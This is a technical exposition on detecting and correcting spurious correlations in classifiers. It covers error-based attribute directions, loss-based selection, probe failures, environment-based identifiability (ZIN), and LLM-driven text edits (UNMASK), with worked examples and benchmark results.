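About a third of the flagged landbirds are on water, compared with under 2% of the unflagged ones, so *m* − *k* is about 0.32. If the flagged birds were also harder to see, by the same amount as in the earlier two-coordinate example, the estimated direction would be about 57 degrees from the background's direction.

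These false alarms affect retraining less than they affect an average. When Kumar retrained with the flagged and unflagged images as groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. Giving extra weight to an aligned image does little harm in retraining, but anything that the 293 flagged aligned images have in common shifts an average.

These results come from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. A simpler explanation than memorisation is that the blur removes the fine detail of the bird but keeps the coarse shapes and colours of the background, so the network may rely on the background because little else remains. If so, the test would work badly for a hidden attribute that is itself a fine detail, such as a small metal token on an X-ray.

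### Selecting by loss

The loss indicates how wrong a prediction is, so it could help separate narrow misses from the mistakes that the hidden attribute causes. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss in a method called EVaLS. The method takes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class in a held-out set and retrains the last layer on them.

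Their measurements on blond people in CelebA illustrate why this might work. The classifier's output, which is positive when it predicts "blond", averaged −1.0 for men and 6.4 for women, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 6.5. If both distributions were bell curves, the classifier would misclassify 55% of the men and 16% of the women. Only about 6% of blond people in the dataset are men, so men would make up about 18% of all the mistakes, but about 58% of the pictures with an output below −10.

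To test this, the researchers replaced the high-loss examples with misclassified ones and the low-loss examples with random correct ones. Worst-group accuracy over three runs was as follows (UrbanCars consists of composite pictures of cars and has two hidden attributes):

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified and random correct examples | 77.8% ± 5.2 | 85.9% ± 1.0 | 78.4% ± 4.5 |
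| Highest and lowest loss | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 82.1% ± 0.9 |

Selecting by loss clearly helped on Waterbirds and perhaps on UrbanCars, but not on CelebA, even though the calculation suggests a large benefit there. Wrong labels may explain this. An image of a dark-haired woman labelled as blond has a very high loss, so selecting the images with the highest loss also selects mislabelled ones.

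Mistakes were an even worse guide for choosing the method's settings. EVaLS divides a separate set of examples into parts and chooses the settings by the accuracy in the worst part. It normally looks for parts in which rescaling the classifier's outputs would change the loss as much as possible. When Ghaznavi and colleagues instead divided each class into mistakes and correct predictions, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 85.3% to 48.4%. They attribute this to wrong labels and corrupted images, since settings that do well on such examples need not do well on blond men. Dividing the examples by the mistakes of a random last layer gave 78.1%.

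When the classifier gets examples that conflict with the bias right, they weaken the contrast between its correct and incorrect predictions. Yang and colleagues replaced the error set in *Just Train Twice* with groups from their own clustering, which raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points.

Neither a high loss nor a change under blur reveals why a picture is difficult. Comparing several embeddings, as CHORD does, can help if they represent the same pictures differently, but a bird hidden behind reeds is likely to be difficult in all of them.

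### Features that accompany the attribute

When the independence condition fails, the displacement also includes features that occur with the attribute, such as the visible legs of ducks on land. A fitted boundary can pick up another feature even when that feature is equally common in both groups overall.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study probes, which are classifiers trained to predict an attribute from an embedding. They choose conditions that should favour the probe. The attribute has its own coordinates, which are enough to predict it perfectly, and the probe has a flat boundary with the widest possible margin. They prove that the probe still uses other coordinates if these separate the attribute's values among the examples closest to the ideal boundary.

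This happens because only the closest examples determine the margin. Suppose the first coordinate measures the background and the second measures how visible the legs are. Half of the land pictures are at (1, 0.5) and half at (2, −0.5), while the water pictures are at (−1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The first coordinate alone separates land from water with a margin of 1. Tilting the boundary's normal to point along (1, 0.5) moves the closest pictures further from the boundary, which increases the margin to 1.12. The pictures at (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5) move closer to the boundary but are still further from it than the others.

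The boundary normal is about 27 degrees away from the background's direction, although legs are equally visible in both groups on average. The displacement, (3, 0), points exactly in the background's direction. Fitting an SVM to correct and incorrect predictions also favors a wide margin, so its boundary can tilt for the same reason, and the labels are much less reliable.

The error matters most when someone tries to remove the attribute by projecting the embeddings onto the space perpendicular to the normal. In the example, the second coordinate *z*₂ becomes 0.8*z*₂ − 0.4*z*₁. A classifier that used only the legs would now respond to the background as well. Kumar and colleagues prove that the projection can mix features like this, and that later projections can't undo the mixing.

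In experiments on three text tasks and an artificial one, repeated projection removed more of the features the main task needed as the attribute's correlation with that task grew, until the classifier was only guessing. A drop in accuracy after removing a direction is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the attribute.

The displacement is the better choice when only the closest examples cause the tilt, and it also did better in Pahde and colleagues' comparison with known shifts. But if the attribute and the other feature occur together on average, both vectors are wrong. Correcting them then requires data that break the link, such as more pictures of ducks on land with hidden legs, or the same pictures with edited backgrounds.

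### Two hidden attributes at once

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The class is the type of car, and both the background and the object correlate with it. If a classifier relies on both, a single comparison of its correct and incorrect predictions returns a mixture of the two. Class scores or clusters can sometimes separate them.

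Another approach is to give a language model only the names of the classes and ask which attributes are likely to mislead a classifier. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that do this, RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini. They turn the language model's suggestions into directions in CLIP's embedding space and suppress those directions.

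A linear classifier trained on the original CLIP embeddings reached 38.7% accuracy in the worst group where both attributes conflict with the class. Accuracy fell to 11.3% after the embeddings were treated with PRISM-mini, 8.1% with RoboShot and 3.2% with PRISM. The language model was unlikely to guess the second attribute, because the dataset's makers had pasted the objects into the images.

Wrong guesses explain only part of the failure. When the researchers supplied the names of both true attributes, accuracy rose to 21.0% for PRISM-mini and 17.7% for PRISM, still well below the accuracy without treatment.

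Mertia and colleagues suggest that this is because the directions for the two attributes overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one would leave part of the other, and the classifier would rely on what remains. This makes sense if the method removes only one attribute, but it is less convincing for PRISM-mini with both attributes named, since projecting out both directions removes them completely, however much they overlap. Their other suggestion, that the treatment also damages the features that define the class, fits better, because average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.6% for PRISM-mini and 67.9% for PRISM, even with the true names. The directions may also be inaccurate, because they come from captions rather than pictures.

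The result also depends on the final classifier. When the researchers assigned each picture to the class with the closest caption instead of training a linear classifier, accuracy in the worst group was 0% without treatment and 30.7% for PRISM with the true names.

Their own method looks for pairs of pictures from different classes that are unusually close in the embedding, and it uses neither names nor mistakes. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all cross-class pairs share a background or an object type, compared with 94.8% of the 986 closest pairs that the method selected. Of those selected pairs, 47.6% share both. A background shared by two pictures from different classes is usual for one class and unusual for the other, so one of the pictures is bias-conflicting.

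The method then learns a linear transformation of the embeddings that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together distant pictures of the same class. A linear classifier trained on the transformed embeddings reached 81.2% accuracy in the worst group and 90.6% on average. Accuracy in the worst group fell to 48.4% without the pulling and to 6.5% without the pushing.

This method repairs the classifier without separating or naming the two attributes. It may also be sensitive to wrong labels. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks like other landbirds, so it would form many close pairs with them, and the method would wrongly push these pictures of landbirds apart.

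Ghaznavi and colleagues also found that retraining can work without separating the attributes. They placed pictures of vehicles and animals above a coloured digit or garment. The type of lower picture (digit or garment) matched the class in 75% of cases, and its colour matched in 95%. Ordinary training gave 36.8% worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer with labels for digit or garment, but not colour, raised this to 42.7%, while EVaLS reached 51.2% without group labels. However, EVaLS lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 77.5%.

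### Weak and rare correlations

Most benchmarks contain a strong correlation that affects every picture. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that this is unusual in real data. They measure two things. The *magnitude* of a bias is how much a value *a* of the hidden attribute changes the class probabilities:

Σ P(*y*) · log [P(*y*) / P(*y* | *a*)], summed over the classes *y*.

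With two equally common classes and natural logarithms, this is 0.83 if 95% of the examples with the value belong to one class, but only 0.09 if 70% do. The *prevalence* is the share of examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds some threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 in the standard benchmarks. It is only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of assessments of convicted criminals. Most examples in these two datasets are *bias-neutral*, meaning that knowing their value of the attribute does little to help predict the class.

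Bias-neutral examples dilute the signal in the mistakes. Suppose 1% of a class is conflicting, 9% is aligned and 90% is neutral, with error rates of 40%, 5% and 10%. Then only about 4% of the mistakes are on conflicting examples. If the attribute's coordinate is +1 for conflicting examples, −1 for aligned ones and 0 for neutral ones, the mistakes and the correct predictions differ by only 0.08 on average along it. If they also differed by 1 in difficulty, the direction between them would tilt 85 degrees away from the attribute and reflect almost entirely difficulty.

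Kuang and colleagues measured how this affects retraining. They trained classifiers on coloured digits with different kinds of bias and tested them on balanced data:

| Correlation in the training data | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | With shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
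| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

*Learning from Failure* helped only when the correlation was strong and common. Otherwise, its first network learned the digits themselves from the many neutral examples. Because the first network then classified these examples correctly, the second network gave them little weight, even though they were the best source of information about the digits.

The remedy is to stop the first network from learning the class properly. The researchers cut its training pictures into patches and shuffled them, which destroys a digit's shape but keeps its colour. This removed nearly all the damage on coloured digits. But on small photographs with no deliberately added bias, accuracy was still only 57.3%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training.

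Shuffling works only if it damages the hidden attribute less than the class. This is usually true of colour and texture, but shuffling an image of a fisherman holding a fish might make both unrecognisable. Ordinary training was still the best option in the three rows of the table where the bias was rare, weak or absent.

*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found similar results by testing selection by loss on versions of Waterbirds with 70% to 100% of the training pictures aligned. At 95%, selecting by loss raised worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 86.9%. At 70%, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.4% to 79.7%. Selecting only the correct predictions by loss, and the mistakes at random, gave 84.7%. The researchers conclude that when the correlation is weak, many mistakes have causes other than the hidden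 attribute, so a high loss no longer identifies conflicting examples.

### Too few informative mistakes

With a small error set, random variation can overwhelm the signal even if the other assumptions hold.

Suppose a class has *n*₁ mistakes and *n*₀ correct predictions. Let *d* be the number of dimensions, and suppose that within each group, every coordinate varies independently with standard deviation σ. If δ is the displacement between the conflicting and the aligned group, the two lengths to compare are

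signal = (*m* − *k*)‖δ‖ and noise ≈ σ√[*d*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)].

The noise is nearly perpendicular to the signal, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is therefore about signal/√(signal² + noise²).

Take the waterbirds in an audit set of 1,199 pictures, with the error rates from *Just Train Twice* and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the size in Stromberg and colleagues' experiments. Let the two groups be 4σ apart, so that someone with background labels could sort about 98% of the pictures correctly. The results are:

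| Backgrounds in the audit set | Mistakes on waterbirds | Signal | Noise | Angle with 2,048 dimensions | Angle with 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training set | 14 | 1.0σ | 12.6σ | 86° | 64° |
| Balanced | 41 | 1.8σ | 7.7σ | 77° | 34° |

When the audit set has the training proportions, the estimated direction is almost perpendicular to the true one. Reducing the angle to about 26 degrees would take roughly 9,700 mistakes, which would require an audit set with about 200,000 waterbirds. In a balanced set, about 3,200 mistakes from 20,000 waterbirds would be enough. The number of mistakes required is proportional to the number of dimensions and inversely proportional to (*m* − *k*)².

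Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the noise depends on how many directions account for most of the variation. The column for 50 dimensions shows a favourable case. Keeping only the directions along which the pictures vary most can help achieve this, but the hidden attribute's direction has to be among them.

A useless direction can look excellent on the audit set. In the first row of the table, the mistakes and the correct predictions would be more than 12 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, because that direction fits accidental features of those 14 pictures. On new pictures, they would be less than 0.1 apart. A fitted boundary has the same problem. With fewer than 300 pictures in 2,048 dimensions, some flat boundary will normally separate the two sets perfectly, even if the marks are random.

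A simple check for noise is to split the audit set at random, estimate the direction in each half and compare the two estimates. Their expected cosine is only about 0.003 in the first row and about 0.5 for a balanced set with 50 dimensions. This check does not detect a tilt caused by difficulty or accompanying features.

We can collect more mistakes without new pictures by training several classifiers on different parts of the data and recording each one's mistakes on the rest, as XRM does with two halves. But more data doesn't help if the audit set contains no conflicting examples. Then *m* and *k* are both zero, and the resulting direction reflects difficulty or chance. Ghaznavi and colleagues faced this problem when they made versions of Waterbirds with 99% and 100% aligned training pictures. They kept the retraining data at 95% aligned because their method needs at least a few conflicting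 examples.

This case is also the hardest to notice, because the classifier looks accurate and its few mistakes look unrelated. To find the attribute, one would have to deliberately collect unusual examples or create them with an image generator.

### Symptoms and remedies

Several of these problems can occur together. The last row gives the result of the calculation above, and the others give experimental results.

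| Violated condition | Visible symptom | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct | Typical "mistakes" are clear examples of another class | SELF fell from 92.8% to 7.6% on Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels | Vote among nearest neighbours, with a person checking the changes |
| Within a group, all examples are equally likely to be misclassified | Typical mistakes are blurred, small or partly hidden | Only 36.6% of the images that Kumar's blur test flagged were conflicting | Select by loss if the labels are reliable; compare several embeddings |
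| Other features are independent of the attribute | Pictures at one end share several properties | Removing a probe's direction eventually left classifiers guessing | Use the displacement; add data that break the link |
| There is only one hidden attribute | The pictures at one end show different attributes | Removing both named attributes gave 21.0% or less on UrbanCars, against 38.7% untreated | Use class scores or clusters; retrain without naming the attributes |
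| The correlation is strong and common | Mistakes have no common theme | *Learning from Failure* fell to 70.2% on unbiased digits, against 94.1% for ordinary training | Shuffle patches when training the biased network, or keep ordinary training |
| There are enough conflicting mistakes | Directions from two halves of the audit set disagree | An error of 86° with 14 mistakes and 2,048 dimensions | Collect more conflicting examples; use fewer dimensions |

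## Whether the attribute found is spurious

Comparing a classifier's mistakes with its correct predictions can reveal which attribute separates the two. Even if the comparison recovers that attribute's direction exactly, we still don't know whether the attribute is spurious or part of what defines the class. We need to know this before repairing the classifier, because a bird classifier should stop relying on the background but not on the shape of the bird.

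### The same data with the roles exchanged

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe two processes that produce the same data, although the core feature in one is the spurious feature in the other. Each example is a handwritten 0 or 1 drawn in red or green. Shape, colour and class each have two values, so a shape or colour either "matches" the class or does not. Half of the data come from each of two environments, which are settings such as different hospitals or years.

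| Step | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the shape at random | Choose the colour at random |
| 2 | Choose a class that matches the shape in 75% of cases | Choose a class that matches the colour in 85% of cases |
| 3 | Choose a colour that matches the class in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other | Choose a shape that matches the class in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other |

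When we pool the environments, both processes give the same proportions. Shape and colour both match the class in 63.75% of the examples, only the colour matches in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

The most accurate classifier for these data always follows the colour. It misclassifies the 15% of examples whose colour conflicts with the class. The shape matches the class in 75% of the mistakes and 75% of the correct predictions. The uniformity and independence conditions both hold, and the comparison returns only colour.

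If shape is the core feature, the classifier's reliance on colour is a real problem. In a new environment where the colour matches the class only 10% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 10%, while a classifier that followed the shape would stay at 75%. If colour is the core feature, the mistakes come only from noise in the labels, and the classifier needs no repair. Making it follow the shape would lower its accuracy to 75%, or to 10% in a new environment where the shape matches the class only 10% of the time.

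No analysis of the mistakes can distinguish the two cases, because whether a fixed classifier is right about an example depends only on the example and its class, and these have the same distribution in both.

Lin and colleagues trained several methods on images from each process and tested them in an environment where the spurious feature matched the class in only 10% of cases. EIIL uses an ordinary classifier to divide the data into artificial environments. Invariant risk minimisation received the true environments and searched for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

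| Method | Shape is core: training | Shape is core: test | Colour is core: training | Colour is core: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Each method that was not given the true environments had nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets but failed the test on one of them. *Learning from Failure* mostly followed the colour on both datasets, and EIIL mostly followed the shape. Only the method given the true environments did well on both.

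### Why pooled data are not enough

The example is a case of a general theorem by Lin and colleagues. They define invariant features, which correspond to the core features here, as the direct causes of the label. They prove that for any pooled distribution of examples and classes, another process produces the same distribution but has a spurious feature among the label's causes.

The proof relies on the fact that we can generate a joint distribution in any order. Let *v* be the core feature and *s* the spurious one. Instead of starting with *v*, draw *s* first, then the class *y* from its distribution given *s*, and finally *v* from its distribution given both. This gives

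P(*s*) · P(*y* | *s*) · P(*v* | *y*, *s*) = P(*v*, *s*, *y*),

which is the original distribution. In the new process, though, *s* causes the class.

The theorem's two processes need not be equally plausible. A process in which the forest determines the species of a bird pasted onto it would be absurd, but we can judge this because we know how the pictures were made. Methods that work without such knowledge instead assume something, usually that the first classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions explicitly.

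### Two conditions on additional information

One doesn't always need the exact environments. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable *Z*, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into environments. It minimises

*R*(shared) + λ · Σ [*R*ₖ(shared) − *R*ₖ(own)],

where *R*(shared) is the loss of one classifier on all the data. The sum compares this classifier's loss in environment *k* with the loss of a classifier fitted to that environment alone. If a feature's relationship to the class changes between environments, the separate classifiers do better and the penalty grows. ZIN chooses the division that makes the penalty largest, then looks for features that keep the total small.

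Whether this works depends on two conditions. They use the conditional entropy H(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about the class *Y* that remains once we know *X*.

- **The core features remain stable.** H(*Y* | core features, division) = H(*Y* | core features) for every division based on *Z*. Once we know the core features, *Z* must add nothing about the class.
- **Every spurious feature becomes unstable.** For each spurious feature, some division based on *Z* must make H(*Y* | feature, division) smaller than H(*Y* | feature) by at least a fixed amount.

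In the digits example, dividing the data by the true environments satisfies both conditions. If shape is core, the division lowers the uncertainty about the class given the colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits and leaves the uncertainty given the shape at 0.811. If colour is core, it lowers the uncertainty given the shape from 0.811 to 0.802 bits and leaves the uncertainty given the colour at 0.610. The differences are small, but in each case the uncertainty falls only for the attribute that isn't core.

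The conditions are sufficient if ZIN selects from separate features, λ is in a suitable range, and every feature adds some information about the class. They are also necessary for ZIN to succeed. If the first condition fails, some division makes a core feature look unstable, and a strong penalty leads ZIN to discard it. If the second fails, ZIN never penalizes at least one spurious feature and keeps it because it improves the predictions. This proof of necessity applies only to ZIN, so it doesn't rule out that methods with other sources of information could succeed without these conditions.

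In a simulation with examples spread over a square, the spurious feature matched the class in 99.9% of cases in one half and 80% in the other. The core feature matched the class in 80% of cases in both halves. When *Z* was the example's position, accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 77.3%. It fell to 16.8% when *Z* was only the coordinate along which nothing changed, which violates the second condition, and to 26.0% when *Z* was the example's own features, which violates the first.

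Real auxiliary variables are harder to judge. On CelebA, with smiling as the class and gender as the hidden attribute, ordinary training gave a worst accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN gave the same result with one other annotated attribute as *Z*, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels gave 75.0%. More attributes make it more likely that some division of the data exposes gender. But one of the seven was high cheekbones, which may well be an effect of smiling, and Lin and colleagues warn against variables that the class influences.

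### How different the environments must be

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study how different the environments must be and how many examples they must contain. Their model has *d* dimensions, of which *k* contain the core features and the other *d* − *k* contain the spurious ones. All variables are normally distributed, and the relationship between the core features and the class is the same in every environment.

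To test whether a *k*-dimensional subspace *V* could contain the core features, they define its *invariance gap*. This is the largest value, over all pairs of environments *e* and *e*′, of the average of

KL(P_e(*y* | *x*_V) ‖ P_e′(*y* | *x*_V)),

where *x*_V is the part of the example in *V*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The true core subspace has a gap of zero. The criterion identifies it if no other *k*-dimensional subspace does, which is nearly a restatement of the definition. The more useful result says when this happens.

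For that result, suppose the spurious part of an example in environment *e* equals μ_e*y* plus noise, so the vector μ_e describes how the spurious features follow the class there. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core subspace. If the differences between these vectors point in enough directions to span all *d* − *k* spurious dimensions, the core subspace is identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences. Zhou and colleagues express this as a condition on the rank of

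*F* = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

summed over all pairs of environments, which must equal *d* − *k*. With *E* environments, the rank is at most *E* − 1, so this condition needs at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments.

Two spurious features, such as a background and an object beside a car, therefore need three environments. Suppose there are only two, with μ = (2, 1) in one and (1, 0) in the other. Both features change, but the background minus the object follows the class with strength 1 in both environments, so this combination looks stable although it is entirely spurious. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since fewer environments can be enough if the features have additional structure.

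The number of examples depends on the *environment separation* γ. It measures how far the average of a spurious feature, given the core features, differs between environments, using the feature for which this difference is largest. If every spurious direction varies enough relative to γ, the critical number of examples per environment is

*n** = *C* · *k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²).

No method can guarantee an accurate answer with fewer than half this number. With more than twice this number, some method has an average squared error of at most a constant times *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*nE*γ²), so halving the separation γ quadruples the data required. The theorem doesn't specify the constants and assumes that the estimation problem is well behaved near the true subspace, so we can't use it to calculate how many photographs to collect.

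Their simulations mostly used 20 features, four of them core, and four environments. Increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features found from 20%, the share expected from random selection, to 100%. The rank condition would require 17 environments, far more than four, but each feature here was either core or spurious, so the method didn't have to handle mixtures.

The results on standard benchmarks are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation rose from 74% at what Zhou and colleagues call low diversity to 86% at high diversity. But they used the strength of the bias as a stand-in for diversity, and a weaker bias makes the task easier for every method. Ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

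Even when there is enough data to identify the core subspace, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a related problem is as hard as they assume, there are cases where an exhaustive search could find the core subspace but no efficient algorithm can. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

### Why mistakes are not a second environment

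The division of the data into correct predictions and mistakes depends on the class and on the feature that the classifier uses. A real environment exists independently of the classifier, so these two groups are not real environments, even though the attribute's relationship to the class differs greatly between them.

For the classifier that follows the colour, the colour matches the class in every correct prediction and in no mistake. Dividing the examples by correctness therefore reduces the uncertainty about the class given the colour from 0.610 bits to zero, while the uncertainty given the shape stays at 0.811 bits. These numbers are the same whichever feature is core, but the division satisfies both of Lin and colleagues' conditions if the core feature is shape and violates both if it is colour.

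Dividing the examples into correct and incorrect predictions makes whatever the classifier relies on look unstable. If the classifier had relied on shape, shape would have looked unstable instead of colour. EIIL probably avoided colour in both experiments because the ordinary classifier it used to build its environments relied mainly on colour. A real waterbird classifier uses both the bird and the background, so both would look unstable.

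Lin and colleagues prove that the first condition fails if the division can assign a separate value to every combination of example and class. A correctness mark has only two values, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. In their simulation on the square, ZIN's worst accuracy was 58.9% when it divided the data by the features and the class, compared with 77.3% when it used the position.

Comparing correct and incorrect predictions also gives only one difference between groups, so even in the favourable case it could expose only one spurious direction. The classifier's mistakes can help identify an attribute to investigate, but showing that the attribute is spurious requires other evidence.

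### Other environments, human judgement and edits

Data from another environment can provide this evidence without retraining. In the example, the classifier that follows colour has an error rate of 20% in one environment and 10% in the other if colour is spurious, and 15% in both if colour is core. With 200 examples from each environment, a difference of 10 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, so it would usually be noticeable.

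A stable error rate is less conclusive. If every hospital in the study photographs severe cases with the same portable machine, the marks it leaves on the images will predict illness equally well in all of them. The second condition then fails, and a purely statistical method would keep the marks as a valid feature.

A person who can name the attribute may be able to tell immediately whether it is spurious. People don't need data from a second environment to know that a bamboo forest doesn't make a bird a landbird. But this judgment requires a correct name for the attribute and a clear definition of the class. It is harder when the class is loosely defined, such as "toxic comment", or when an attribute in an X-ray might be either a sign of disease or a product of the equipment.

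Another approach is to change the attribute and leave everything else alone. An edited example allows two separate tests:

| | The correct answer stays the same | The correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier's answer changes** | It relies on a spurious attribute | It relies on a core feature, as it should |
| **The classifier's answer stays the same** | It doesn't rely on the attribute here | It misses a core feature |

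The classifier itself reveals which row applies. Choosing the column requires a person, or some other source of correct labels for the edited examples.

### Removing features from text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate such edits for text classifiers. Their main test uses BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, in which the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The method works as follows:

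1. A large language model reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One such program checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation.
2. After removing faulty and duplicate programs, statistical tests on two separate parts of the data select patterns associated with a class. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to ten.
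3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated class is wrong. The classifier must predict that class more often there than when the pattern is absent, so this step also relies on mistakes.
4. The language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new text without seeing the original label.
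5. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the classifier's average probability for the associated class by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap between the sentences lowered BERT's probability that the hypothesis follows by 11 to 15 points, depending on the definition of overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points. The three patterns that only BERT relied on were word combinations, such as "and" in the premise with "never" in the hypothesis.

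All three sources of evidence support calling word overlap spurious. The edits show that the classifiers use it. People judge that it isn't decisive, since "the lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "the judge thanked the lawyer". On HANS, a test set designed to make overlap misleading, BERT was right on less than 10% of the pairs where the hypothesis did not follow. Retraining BERT with the discovered patterns raised its overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%.

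Whether negation is spurious is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava regard it as logically independent of whether two sentences contradict each other. They are right about a rule that predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears. But in "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open", the negation creates the contradiction.

Removing negation without changing the correct answer is also difficult. A human reviewer checked 50 edited MultiNLI examples and judged that the answer had changed in five, all borderline cases such as "never" becoming "rarely". If 10% of the edits really change the answer, a classifier that responds correctly to them could lower the average probability by up to 10 points, enough to explain the whole drop for negation. If the borderline cases don't count, none of the 50 answers changed, and this explanation no longer holds.

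The failure of the tenth pattern also does not prove that the classifiers ignore it. The pattern pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it had the strongest association with its class of all ten. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, about as much as for negation, but there were only 27 edited examples. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

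### Using an attribute and being wrong to use it

In film reviews, by contrast, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" express the sentiment that a classifier should recognise. The method tested five such patterns on one collection of reviews and eight on another, and found that BERT exploited none of them. The average shifts were only 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as confirmation that the test does not flag legitimate features as spurious.

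The classifier may still use these words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the new text had to express the same opinion in some other way, which the classifier could also recognise. When the researchers instead erased the directions for these patterns from the network's embeddings, accuracy on one collection fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This intervention was much broader, but it suggests that the classifier does rely on the information those words carry.

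The test can separate sentiment words from superficial patterns because its edits keep the correct answer fixed. This requires judging what the correct answer is, which a language model does here. The instructions for proposing patterns also call for ones that are not essential to the task. UNMASK thus adds the kind of information that the pooled data lack, so it is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem.

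The results for CivilComments show that this safeguard isn't reliable. All ten patterns the method selected there counted as exploited. Removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 46 to 49 points in one training run. The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would consider part of what makes a comment toxic. The size of each drop is also uncertain, because when several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them all. Some of the drop for ethnic terms may therefore come from insults in the same comment.

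Reducing a classifier's reliance on an attribute can also make it less accurate on some inputs. Ravuru and Srivastava compared retraining based on their patterns with retraining based on simple word statistics. With one retraining method, their patterns gave higher accuracy on harmless comments about each of the eight demographic groups in the dataset, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about each group. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a toxic comment than to flag a harmless one.
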